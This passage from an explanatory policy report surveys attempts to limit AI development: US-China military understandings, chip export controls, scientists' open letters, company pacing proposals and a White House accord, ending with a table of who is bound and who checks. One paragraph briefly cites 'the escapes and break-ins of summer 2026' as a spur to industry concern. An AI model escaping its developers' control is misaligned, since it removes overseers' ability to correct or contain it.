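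American military policy also fits poorly with the promise Bessent described. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. On 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, the conference in Geneva ended with the United States still opposed to binding rules on autonomous weapons. Washington may prefer an understanding with Beijing because it could interpret the terms for itself, whereas lawyers and smaller countries would also have a say in interpreting a treaty.

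Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. The new measures also cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Under limits on sales alone, a company that cannot buy a chip can still rent time on one in a third country. Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. Bessent said these companies had ordered few H200s because China wanted to build its own chips.

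These export controls are the strongest legal limit any government has put on another country's AI development. They slow only China, which is behind and has not agreed to them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead would let American companies take more care, but the resentment the controls cause could cancel the benefit. The controls could still help a later agreement. Officials who know who rents large numbers of chips would already have part of the information inspectors need, and the United States could offer China more chips in return for accepting inspections.

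Either country could suspect that a freeze would favor the other. Trump said after the September summit that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan. China could fear that a freeze would make the American lead permanent. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on. Bessent has made agreement harder by claiming that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, although the best-documented attack of 2026 came from OpenAI's models.

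Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The meeting had not taken place by early December. A joint text on human control issued there would confirm Bessent's account, but a written list of reportable incidents would probably be more useful.

### Pressure from scientists and companies

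The strongest demands to limit development have come from outside government. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This was much easier for them to sign because it didn't require them to do anything.

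The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 100,000 others. The statement did not specify who would measure the consensus or enforce the ban. Such a broad group would probably have disagreed on those details.

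After the escapes and break-ins of summer 2026, company leaders began to discuss the pace of development too. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", added to the pressure. On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

- put outside evaluators inside AI companies;
- coordinate the pace of progress across the industry;
- seek cooperation between countries.

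ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. A company can take that step without its competitors, but coordinating the pace requires their cooperation, and American competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have a reason to ask for government involvement, as Amodei did in November when he proposed letting the government block training runs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

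Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on capability. However, an auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own safeguards, which is more checking than any of the military declarations provide.

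Some politicians want much more than has been agreed so far. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would bind only developers within American reach, and the argument about China would begin again.

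### Who is bound and who checks

| Commitment | Who is bound | To what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration (2023) | Nearly 60 governments, politically | Testing, oversight and a way to switch off military AI | Each government checks itself |
| A Coruña declaration (2026) | 35 governments, politically | Human responsibility for AI weapons | Each government checks itself |
| Lima statement (2024) | The United States and China, politically | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
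| Geneva mandate (2026) | The convention's 128 members | Developing an instrument by 2028 | The members together |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | The United States and China, on Bessent's account | Human involvement in major military operations | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | The United States and China, politically | Talks and an incident channel | Each can see whether the other turns up, but not what it leaves out |
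| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, voluntarily | Not building models above their own risk thresholds | The companies, with some publication |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and audits | An external auditor |
| Chip export controls (since 2022) | Companies within reach of American law | Not supplying China with the best chips | The Commerce Department, with legal penalties |

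Only the measure in the last row lets a government punish violations, and it is an American restriction on China, not an agreement with it. The Seoul commitments and the accord come closest to restraining development, but they depend on companies that lose customers if they hold back alone. None of the measures covers secret state projects or people adapting open-weight models at home.
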